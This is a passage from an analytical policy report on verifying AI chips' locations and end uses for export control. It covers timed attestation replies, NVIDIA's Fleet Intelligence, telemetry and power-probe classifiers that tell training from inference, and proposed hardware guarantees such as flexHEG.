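Radio links and some newer kinds of fibre are faster than ordinary fibre. A cautious verifier could therefore assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The 10 ms circle would then have a radius of 1,500 km, and the verifier would need a reply within about 12 ms to rule out Hainan. But more chips that are where their owners say they are would seem too far away. IAPS estimated from experiments with real ping times that this could happen in more than half of cases.

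The device certificate shows which chip signed the reply. Without a signature, any computer in Johor could answer on behalf of a GPU in Shenzhen. As in any attestation check, the random number prevents anyone from replying with a stored signature.

### How signing time and indirect routes widen the circle

The circle's radius is usually much larger than the GPU's real distance from the landmark. The table shows an example for a GPU 400 km away, with invented but plausible delays.

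| Source of delay | Added to the round trip | Total so far | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre in a straight line | 4 ms | 4 ms | 400 km |
| A cable route 50% longer than the straight line | 2 ms | 6 ms | 600 km |
| Routers and the host server | 1 ms | 7 ms | 700 km |
| Signing inside the GPU | 5 ms | 12 ms | 1,200 km |

Detours of this size are common. IAPS describes data travelling 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, though the two cities are about 7,500 km apart. Some connections are far worse. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

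Signing time could be a bigger problem. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip of over 200 ms doesn't rule out any location. According to *Confidential compute attestation overview*, documentation from the cloud company io.net, a complete GPU attestation check typically takes 30 to 60 seconds, so a location check would need a much shorter exchange. Much of that time is probably spent collecting measurements and contacting NVIDIA's services, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish how long the signature alone takes. A scheme designer should measure this first.

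The verifier can subtract only the shortest time in which any such GPU could sign. Suppose it instead subtracts a typical signing time of 30 ms, and an operator finds a way to get a signature in 4 ms. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Johor, so a signal needs at least 26 ms to go there and back through fibre. A GPU in Shenzhen could then answer the Johor landmark in 30 ms, and after the subtraction it would seem to be right next to the landmark.

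A more detailed proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics. It suggests calibrating the landmarks by having them ping each other. Since their positions are known, the verifier learns how far signals usually travel in a given time, and it uses a distance limit that about 95% of the measurements fall within. This gives smaller circles than the physical limit would, but roughly one measurement in 20 could produce a circle that excludes the chip's true location. GPUs in the same building share a connection, so a single bad route could make 1,000 correctly declared GPUs look suspicious at once. The proposal therefore recommends flagging a chip only if its measurements stay suspicious over hours or days.

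### Slow replies and false locations

A fast reply is evidence that the chip is near, because a signal can't arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply could still come from a nearby chip, since its operator can always add delay, which enlarges the circle where the chip could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence".

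This asymmetry suits export controls if the operator has to prove that the chip is in a permitted place. A GPU in Shenzhen can't make itself appear to be in Johor by delaying its reply. The verifier sets a time limit and treats any chip that misses it as unverified, whether the cause is smuggling or a poor connection. IAPS considers this easier than locating a chip with no prior information, and the verifier can use a registry to choose the right landmark.

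The time limit is hard to meet near a border. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 6 ms to rule out Qingdao. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. A landmark in the same city as the data centre would help, but signing the reply could take all of the allowed time.

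There are three main ways to make a chip seem closer than it is:

- **A faster connection.** A private fibre line can be quicker than the public internet on which the landmarks were calibrated. It can mislead a verifier that relies on calibration, but can't beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.
- **A compromised landmark.** Someone who controls a landmark can report false times. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a method that combines signed pings with geometry, so that the estimate holds up even if many of the participants are dishonest.
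- **An extracted key.** A computer in Johor that held the private key of a GPU in Shenzhen could answer for it within the time limit.

The third problem is the most serious, because adding landmarks doesn't help. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying GPUs by small physical differences between them instead of by keys. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Someone would also have to record each GPU's fingerprint before the GPU could go missing.

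### Tests on real GPUs

Little public evidence shows how well this works on NVIDIA's H100. Transformer mentions a successful demonstration that used landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' code on Google's servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe an H100 prototype as "rudimentary". Neither account includes the distances, the signing time or the size of the error. The demonstration suggests that an H100 can take part without new hardware and that rented servers can act as landmarks, but it doesn't show whether the method could distinguish Seoul from Qingdao.

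Other experiments give a better idea of the precision.

| What was located | Landmarks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A rented NVIDIA B200 | Many nearby | 79 km |
| A rented NVIDIA V100, an older GPU | Nearest one farther away | 298 km |
| Internet servers in Europe | 80 | Within about 100 km |
| Internet servers in the United States | 450 | Similar |

The first two results come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, which used physical fingerprints because attestation wasn't available on the rented GPUs. The other two come from earlier studies cited in the proposal based on academic interviews.

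IAPS cites a median error below 10 km for recent methods with excellent landmark coverage. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the error at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Either level of accuracy would usually be enough to identify the country, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Good landmark coverage in Europe is little evidence of good coverage in Southeast Asia, where the alleged smuggling routes are, so a pilot there would be more useful than another demonstration elsewhere.

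### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence tool can verify a GPU's location. It announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring data centres. A program that customers install on their servers sends data about the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA has since made the service generally available and says it is publishing the program's source code so that customers can audit it.

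It is less clear how the software determines location. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that it estimates the country from GPU data and the time taken to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. But NVIDIA's introduction to the product doesn't mention timing. It describes a dashboard that groups servers into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location in which they are enrolled. If the customer chooses the zone, the dashboard shows a site the customer declared, much as a registry would. A regulator should therefore ask NVIDIA whether a location in its records comes from timing or from the customer, and how large the error is.

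The software supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers attestation only for the last two. A Hopper GPU, such as an H100 or H200, can appear on the dashboard, but without a signature to prove which chip it is. Hopper GPUs can sign reports for other verification software, so NVIDIA may be able to add attestation for them with an update.

NVIDIA has gradually made the service less optional. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. The 30 November requirement then covered all neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc reports that the records feed into BIS audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. However, Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA hasn't given a start date, listed the chips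 covered or said what happens to companies that refuse.

A company that buys GPUs for its own use may not be covered, and a smuggler can choose not to install the program. The tool would be most useful for detecting when an enrolled GPU stops reporting.

### Satellites, network addresses and inspections

Other methods are more precise than timing but easier to fool, or more expensive.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness | Extra equipment |
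|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | 10–1,000 km | Slow or indirect connections | Landmarks |
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3–100 m | Weak indoors and easy to fake | Antenna |
| Mobile masts and wifi | 50–500 m | Insecure protocols | Antenna |
| Network (IP) address | Often the country | The operator can use a relay | None |
| Live video | The room | Staged or AI-generated images | Cameras |
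| Visit by an inspector | The rack | Cost and access | None |

IAPS cites researchers who built a working GPS spoofing attack for about $200. Some satellites, including Europe's Galileo system, now send authenticated signals, which are harder to forge. To receive them, a data centre would need an antenna with a view of the sky, connected by cable to the servers. But the signals would show only where the antenna was. An operator could leave it on a roof in Johor and forward its readings to GPUs in Shenzhen, so the verifier would still need to time the GPUs' replies.

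Inspecting a data centre by video is cheaper than visiting it, but AI could generate real-time video of one that doesn't exist. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector ask for unpredictable actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras could also sign their footage, and each could be placed in view of another. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and timed replies as highly effective.

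Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. One defendant in the alleged Super Micro scheme with the dummy servers is said to have posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies name their representatives in advance and that inspectors check the representatives' credentials on arrival.

Timed replies can't locate a GPU while it is in a crate or a warehouse, or in a data centre with no outside connection. For disconnected data centres, the Center for AI Safety points to periodic on-site audits, which the Chip Security Act would allow. For connected GPUs, Avellar and Grunewald would use timed replies as the routine check and send inspectors when the results look wrong. This seems sensible, because a missed time limit justifies a visit even though it is weak evidence of a crime.

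### What existing chips can do and what needs new hardware

A basic version needs only a GPU that can already sign attestation reports, software on its host server and a network of landmarks. A better version might need new firmware, and the strongest would need new hardware.

| Improvement | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Timing a signed reply | Software and landmarks, if the GPU can sign quickly enough |
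| A short reply without the full attestation report | Probably a firmware update |
| A consistently fast reply, even when the GPU is busy | Possibly a dedicated circuit in new chips |
| A chip that measures its own distance from landmarks | A clock that the operator can't alter |
| Better protection against key extraction | New chips or tamper-resistant packaging |

A firmware change might avoid the delay from slow signing. The GPU and the landmark could first use the GPU's certified key to agree on a temporary secret in an untimed step. In the timed exchange, the GPU would combine the random number with that secret using a keyed hash, which is usually much faster to compute than a signature. The secret would have to stay inside the GPU, because a CPU with a copy could reply while the GPU was in another country. If the delay in getting messages into and out of the GPU is still too long or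 too variable, the next option would be a dedicated circuit.

A trusted clock in the device would mainly improve privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding secure processors to AI chips, describes a device that contacts the landmarks itself, possibly without identifying itself to them. It could then sign a statement that it is in a permitted area without revealing where. The verifier would have to trust the device's own timing, whereas the basic version relies only on the landmark's clock.

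Tamper protection would do more for enforcement. The same proposal notes that a location check requires only a reliable proof of identity, but that better physical protection for the key would make the result much more trustworthy. This protection wouldn't shrink the circle within which the chip could be.

Estimates of how soon a basic version could be ready vary widely. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, who doesn't think the update would be much work for NVIDIA. Transformer reports that IAPS has suggested it could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years for ping-based tracking. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, according to Transformer, and wouldn't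 help GPUs already sold.

The cost is modest for a company of NVIDIA's size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. The upper figure assumes 500 servers at $25,000 each. Investigating the chips that fail would cost extra.

### Security, privacy and trust

NVIDIA's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). That is a good argument against building in a hidden way to disable a chip, but timing a signed reply doesn't require one. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that experts consulted by Reuters thought location could be verified without weakening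 a chip's security.

Checking location still carries some risk, because new firmware can have bugs and a data centre has to open its firewall to messages between its servers and the landmarks. The data centre can reduce the firewall risk by allowing connections only to listed landmarks and only when its own servers start them. Automatically shutting down chips that fail the location check would be much more dangerous, since a faulty landmark or a cut cable could then stop an honest company's work.

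Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Mulligan that a delay-based check wouldn't reveal what a customer was doing with a chip, or even exactly where the chip was. That is true of the timing data, as long as the landmarks aren't too close. But Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, temperature and how heavily each GPU is used, which a competitor might find valuable. A regulator that wanted only the location could require a separate program that sends only signed replies. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft standard, describes a cryptographic proof that a machine is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates.

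Trust in American products is harder to fix with engineering. In summer 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and remotely shut down (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). That December, NVIDIA said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A customer who doubts this can read the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program, but probably not all the firmware inside the GPU.

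Some foreign buyers may turn to Huawei instead, although Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale. Others may prefer a location check to being refused a licence. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells GPU servers in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about the new export rules "vilifying an entire region", but would install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. Governments that distrust NVIDIA or the United States could run some of the landmarks themselves, and the verifier could compare their measurements with those from the other landmarks.

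## Finding out what the chip is used for

A GPU's response to a landmark server in Johor within the time limit doesn't establish who is using the GPU or what for. The term "end use" combines three questions: who is using the chip, what kind of computation it runs, and for what purpose. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia rents GPUs to a medical company, which trains a model to find tumours in scans. The cloud company's accounts identify the customer, and measurements of the GPUs may show that they are training a model. But nothing in the GPUs distinguishes patient scans from satellite photographs of airfields.

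### Who is using the chip

Renting chips has been an easy way around export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the smuggling indictment, is also suspected of selling this kind of access.

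The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 made licensing depend on who the customer is. As Morrison Foerster explain, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 each. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

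The rule also covers changes of use after export. A cloud company that takes on Chinese customers could therefore need a licence for chips that have not moved.

The cloud company is the obvious party to ask. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that cloud companies can already monitor how much computing power each customer uses, because they bill for it. They may not know who the customer really is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that they verify customers' identities, as banks must. A cloud company would check the customer's registration documents, trace its ultimate parent company and ask whether it plans to resell the computing power.

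The United States has no general requirement of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). Since then, customer checks have mostly come through individual deals and licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* reports that the House has passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access. A milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Voluntary reporting could help an honest provider that suspects a customer, but a provider that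 knowingly sells forbidden access won't report itself.

Lawfare raised three concerns about the 2024 proposal: privacy, other countries' dependence on large American companies, and the reach of US law abroad. A scheme could ease the privacy concern by leaving customer records with the provider and requiring reports only on customers above a certain size. The other two concerns are political. A Malaysian cloud company may well resent having to question its customers for a foreign government, though it might still agree if that is the condition for getting the chips.

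### What a registry or certificate could record about a tenant

A registry could record facts that change slowly, such as whether the owner uses a GPU itself, rents it out by the hour or has leased it to one customer for three years. Recording every hourly tenant would require constant updates, and the registry would then hold the customer lists of competing cloud companies.

It would be simpler for each provider to keep its own rental log, with the chip identifier, the customer, the customer's ultimate parent and the start and end times. An inspector could then pick a GPU and a date, ask who was renting it, and compare the answer with the invoices. The log would also help with the new threshold, because it would let someone add up rentals across customers, which can't be done from a single GPU or customer. If two Chinese companies each rent 400 H200s in one data centre, neither exceeds 760,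 but the rule's wording appears to count them together.

An owner certificate is less suitable. In the Caliptra design a tenant issues its own certificate, so it contains whatever name the tenant chose. A certificate from the cloud company would be only as reliable as the company's customer checks, and for hourly rentals it would have to expire within hours. Neither a log nor a certificate would show whether a tenant lets someone else use its account.

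### What current chips can sign about a computation

A GPU's signed report covers its firmware and settings but not the customer's program. In confidential computing, the server's CPU can supply some of the missing information. When a protected virtual machine starts, an AMD or Intel CPU hashes the virtual machine's initial memory contents and includes the hash in its own attestation report. If the virtual machine also measures each later program as it loads, a verifier can compare the whole software image with an approved one.

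How much an image's hash reveals about the chip's use depends on what the image can do. An image that contains a general toolkit such as PyTorch can train a model or run a chatbot, and its hash is the same either way. The hash of a locked image that can only answer questions with one particular model would reveal much more, but a regulator would have to review the image's code, and the customer would need approval for each new version.

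*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that physical attacks can undermine this kind of evidence. Confidential computing also hides customers' work from the cloud provider, so the provider couldn't inspect their programs without their help.

### Experiments that tell training from inference

A verifier can also try to infer the type of computation from its physical effects. Most research on this is about distinguishing training from inference, which means running a trained model. The distinction matters most for proposed agreements that would limit large training runs.

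A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes some data. In the backward pass, the GPU calculates how to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They sampled these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but it mistook about 3% of other work for training. If that rate held in a data centre where 1,000 GPUs were all running inference, about 30 of them would appear to be training at any given time. A regulator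 could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more real training.

The researchers also tried to fool their own classifier in 20 ways. In the most successful attacks, the evader had a copy of the classifier. One method was to train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and otherwise switch to other work. Such attacks evaded an earlier version of the classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained it on some of these attacks, it caught 43–87% of the kinds it hadn't seen. Training spread across several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

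Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics helps detection, since training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on it. That is true, but a verifier can't apply the ratio directly without knowing how much text the GPU processed. A GPU that trains on a million words could use about as much energy as one that runs inference on three million.

The larger weakness is that the operator's software reports the readings, so an operator could record a day of readings from real inference and replay them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its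 training data. The optimizer update was especially easy to recognise because it causes a brief dip in power.

The researchers then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of the method. The fourth mixed inference with short bursts of low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of parameters. Detection of this method fell to 48–88%, depending on the model, but rose to at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that looks for the dip.

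*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier records the GPU's current during the declared work, and a monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from that recording. The monitor needs no examples of cheating. In H200 recordings from another day, it caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

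| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine built-in readings | Current in the power cables | Current in the power cables |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | About 117 GPU-hours | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised traces of five seconds | 23.4 hours |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on unseen models | 188 of 188 hidden episodes caught |
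| Main weakness | Operator can forge the readings | Needs a probe on the GPU | Operator can corrupt the reference recording |

Kimpson's result of 188 out of 188 is weaker than it looks. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all except about half an hour of that time. The true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour per GPU. The model also had only 168 million parameters, and the evasion methods didn't adapt to the monitor.

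An operator could also tamper with the reference recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training run. It still detected undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on honest work, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would have thought it was working. Kimpson recommends that verifiers supervise the recording and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

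An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm went off almost continuously during ordinary scientific computing, which no one had declared. A regulator would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions.

None of these experiments shows that the methods would work across a cluster of thousands of GPUs with hundreds of customers. Distinguishing training from inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to tell apart, and that models can gain abilities from extra computation during inference. Only parts of current export law depend on the distinction. The November rule counts how much computing power a Chinese customer gets, whether or not the customer trains anything. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably systems that suggest videos or products,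 but none of the three studies tested whether a classifier could identify them.

### Counters, records and limits inside the chip

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests metering, in which a chip keeps a running total of its work and reports the total without revealing the data. The chip could sign the total together with a verifier's random number, and the verifier could subtract last month's figure.

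A meter would be useful for rules based on the size of a training run. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 1,000 of them would need about eight years for such a run, and 30,000 would need about three months. A registry already gives an upper limit on a company's computation, because it shows how many GPUs the company has. A meter would tighten that limit by excluding idle time, but it couldn't distinguish one enormous run from thousands of small ones.

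Shavit's 2023 proposal addresses that problem by keeping records of training. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the owner would keep the data, settings and intermediate versions from each training run. An inspector could then check whether the fingerprints match a declared run, and repeat part of the run to test the record. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to an undeclared model.

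A signed log is reliable only if the readings are protected between the sensor and the signature. Rahman and Tajdari say that before a regulator could rely on readings from an operator's GPUs, their method would need readings that the operator can't alter, a signed channel that prevents replay, and secure startup for the monitoring software. Existing GPUs start securely and sign reports, so NVIDIA might be able to provide much of this through firmware. The company would have to confirm that the firmware can read the sensors without going through software on the host.

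Other proposals restrict what a chip can do instead of reporting on it. rebuilding.tech suggests selling GPUs in fixed sets or limiting the bandwidth of their connections. Training a large model requires many GPUs to exchange results constantly, so a set of eight that could communicate quickly only with each other would be poorly suited to it. They could still run inference for an army, and training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit.

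A regulator could go further and require chips to have a licence to keep working, which would give it some leverage over an owner who refuses an inspection. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed enforcing such licences with a security module in the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) compares two ways of enforcing them. One uses firmware and the security hardware already in chips, which would be quick to deploy but might not survive a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point. The other builds thousands of security blocks into new chips, and each block checks for authorisation separately.

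The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a processor on the device that checks each computation against agreed rules, for example on its type and size. The memo requires that tampering leave the device permanently unusable and that officials be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, divide the design into a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure around the chip. They also consider parts that manufacturers could retrofit and ways to repurpose the network card. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the idea is still at an early design stage.

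Chip makers have little reason to build any of this unless they get something in return. In a January 2024 working paper, which Gargiulo and Kulp cite, RAND looked for mechanisms that would justify exempting chips from the 3A090 and 4A090 classifications. In December 2024, CNAS recommended a similar bargain, in which exported hardware with specified security features would be exempt from new restrictions. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act wouldn't create such a bargain.

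The proposals differ in how soon they could cover the GPUs now in data centres.

| Proposal | What it needs | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and rental logs | Nothing from the chip | Who rents it |
| Signed software image | Deployed processors and GPUs, in confidential-computing mode | Which software started |
| Classifier using built-in readings | Software on deployed GPUs, and an operator who doesn't forge the readings | Probable training |
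| External current probe | Deployed GPUs, a probe and physical access | Probable training, or undeclared work |
| Signed meter | Probably new firmware | Amount of computation |
| Fingerprints of model weights | Probably new firmware | Whether declared training runs match |
| Basic usage licence | New firmware | Nothing about use, but can stop the chip |
| Fixed sets of GPUs | Possibly firmware, but new silicon to resist tampering | Nothing about use, but limits large training runs |
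| Embedded off-switches | New silicon | Nothing about use, but can stop the chip |
| Full flexHEG | New silicon and a secure enclosure | Compliance with rules about the computation |

Even the strongest hardware mechanisms would cover only the chips that include them. According to rebuilding.tech, some mechanisms will probably need years of research before they are secure, so it recommends introducing requirements in stages.

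### Whether monitoring would expose customers' secrets

Companies might reasonably object that a device for monitoring a GPU could also be used to steal from its users. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings show only physical effects, such as heat and power, and never the model or its data. Their reply is fairly reassuring when the device takes only one reading per second.

The objection is stronger against a current probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. But detecting training doesn't seem to require such detailed recordings. Their classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to about 39,000. A regulator could limit the probe to the lower rate and keep only the classifier's output. Researchers would still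 need to test how much information a slower probe could leak.

A probe also has to be attached to the GPU's cables, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authorities would probably need a continuous presence on site. That would be hard to do for 100,000 GPUs, although inspectors could monitor a random sample.

With flexHEGs, customers would have to trust a processor that can block their work. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes an open-source design that all parties could audit. An open design makes it harder to hide a backdoor, but customers would also need evidence that the factory had built the published design. Distrustful governments might want to cut open a few chips to check that they match it.

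Monitoring is least effective against users who want to hide what they are doing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of 20 mechanisms for governing AI in use, found that commercial platforms already offer many of the necessary tools, but that these tools cover less when users are uncooperative or run models on their own hardware.

### Why no chip can observe a purpose

A GPU multiplies large tables of numbers. The same program can use the same operations, in the same order, to outline a tumour in a scan or an aircraft in a satellite image. The Federal Register notice of a 2024 BIS rule lists radar, signals intelligence, jamming and mass surveillance among the possible uses of AI. Each of these has related civilian uses. For example, airports need radar processing, and phone companies need software that recognises speech.

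Access to the data would help, but it wouldn't establish what the computation is for. An inspector who saw satellite images of farmland couldn't tell whether the customer wanted to forecast a harvest or plan a blockade. The purpose can also change after the computation ends. A hospital could train a model in good faith and sell it to an army long after the GPUs had started running other jobs. New chip hardware wouldn't solve this, because the purpose depends on what people plan to do with the results.

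Regulators therefore have to rely on declarations, contracts and inspections. A useful declaration is specific enough that it could be proved false. For example, according to JD Supra, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required the final recipient of some shipments to certify that it wouldn't transfer the chips outside a list of countries, including by renting out access to them. BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, but a licence could contain a similar promise.

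The cloud company can extend the promise to its customers by contract. The contract could forbid military work and resale, and require each large tenant to state its purpose and let an auditor ask questions. If a tenant broke these terms, the company could end the service without waiting for a prosecution.

Technical evidence can then show where to inspect. Suppose the medical company declares that it will train a tumour model on 64 GPUs for a month, but the rental log shows 600 GPUs for six months. An inspector can ask about the difference, visit the company, read its contracts with hospitals, find out who pays for the work and speak to the engineers. A company with no hospital contracts and a defence ministry among its customers would need to explain what it was using the GPUs for, even if every GPU had passed its attestation check.
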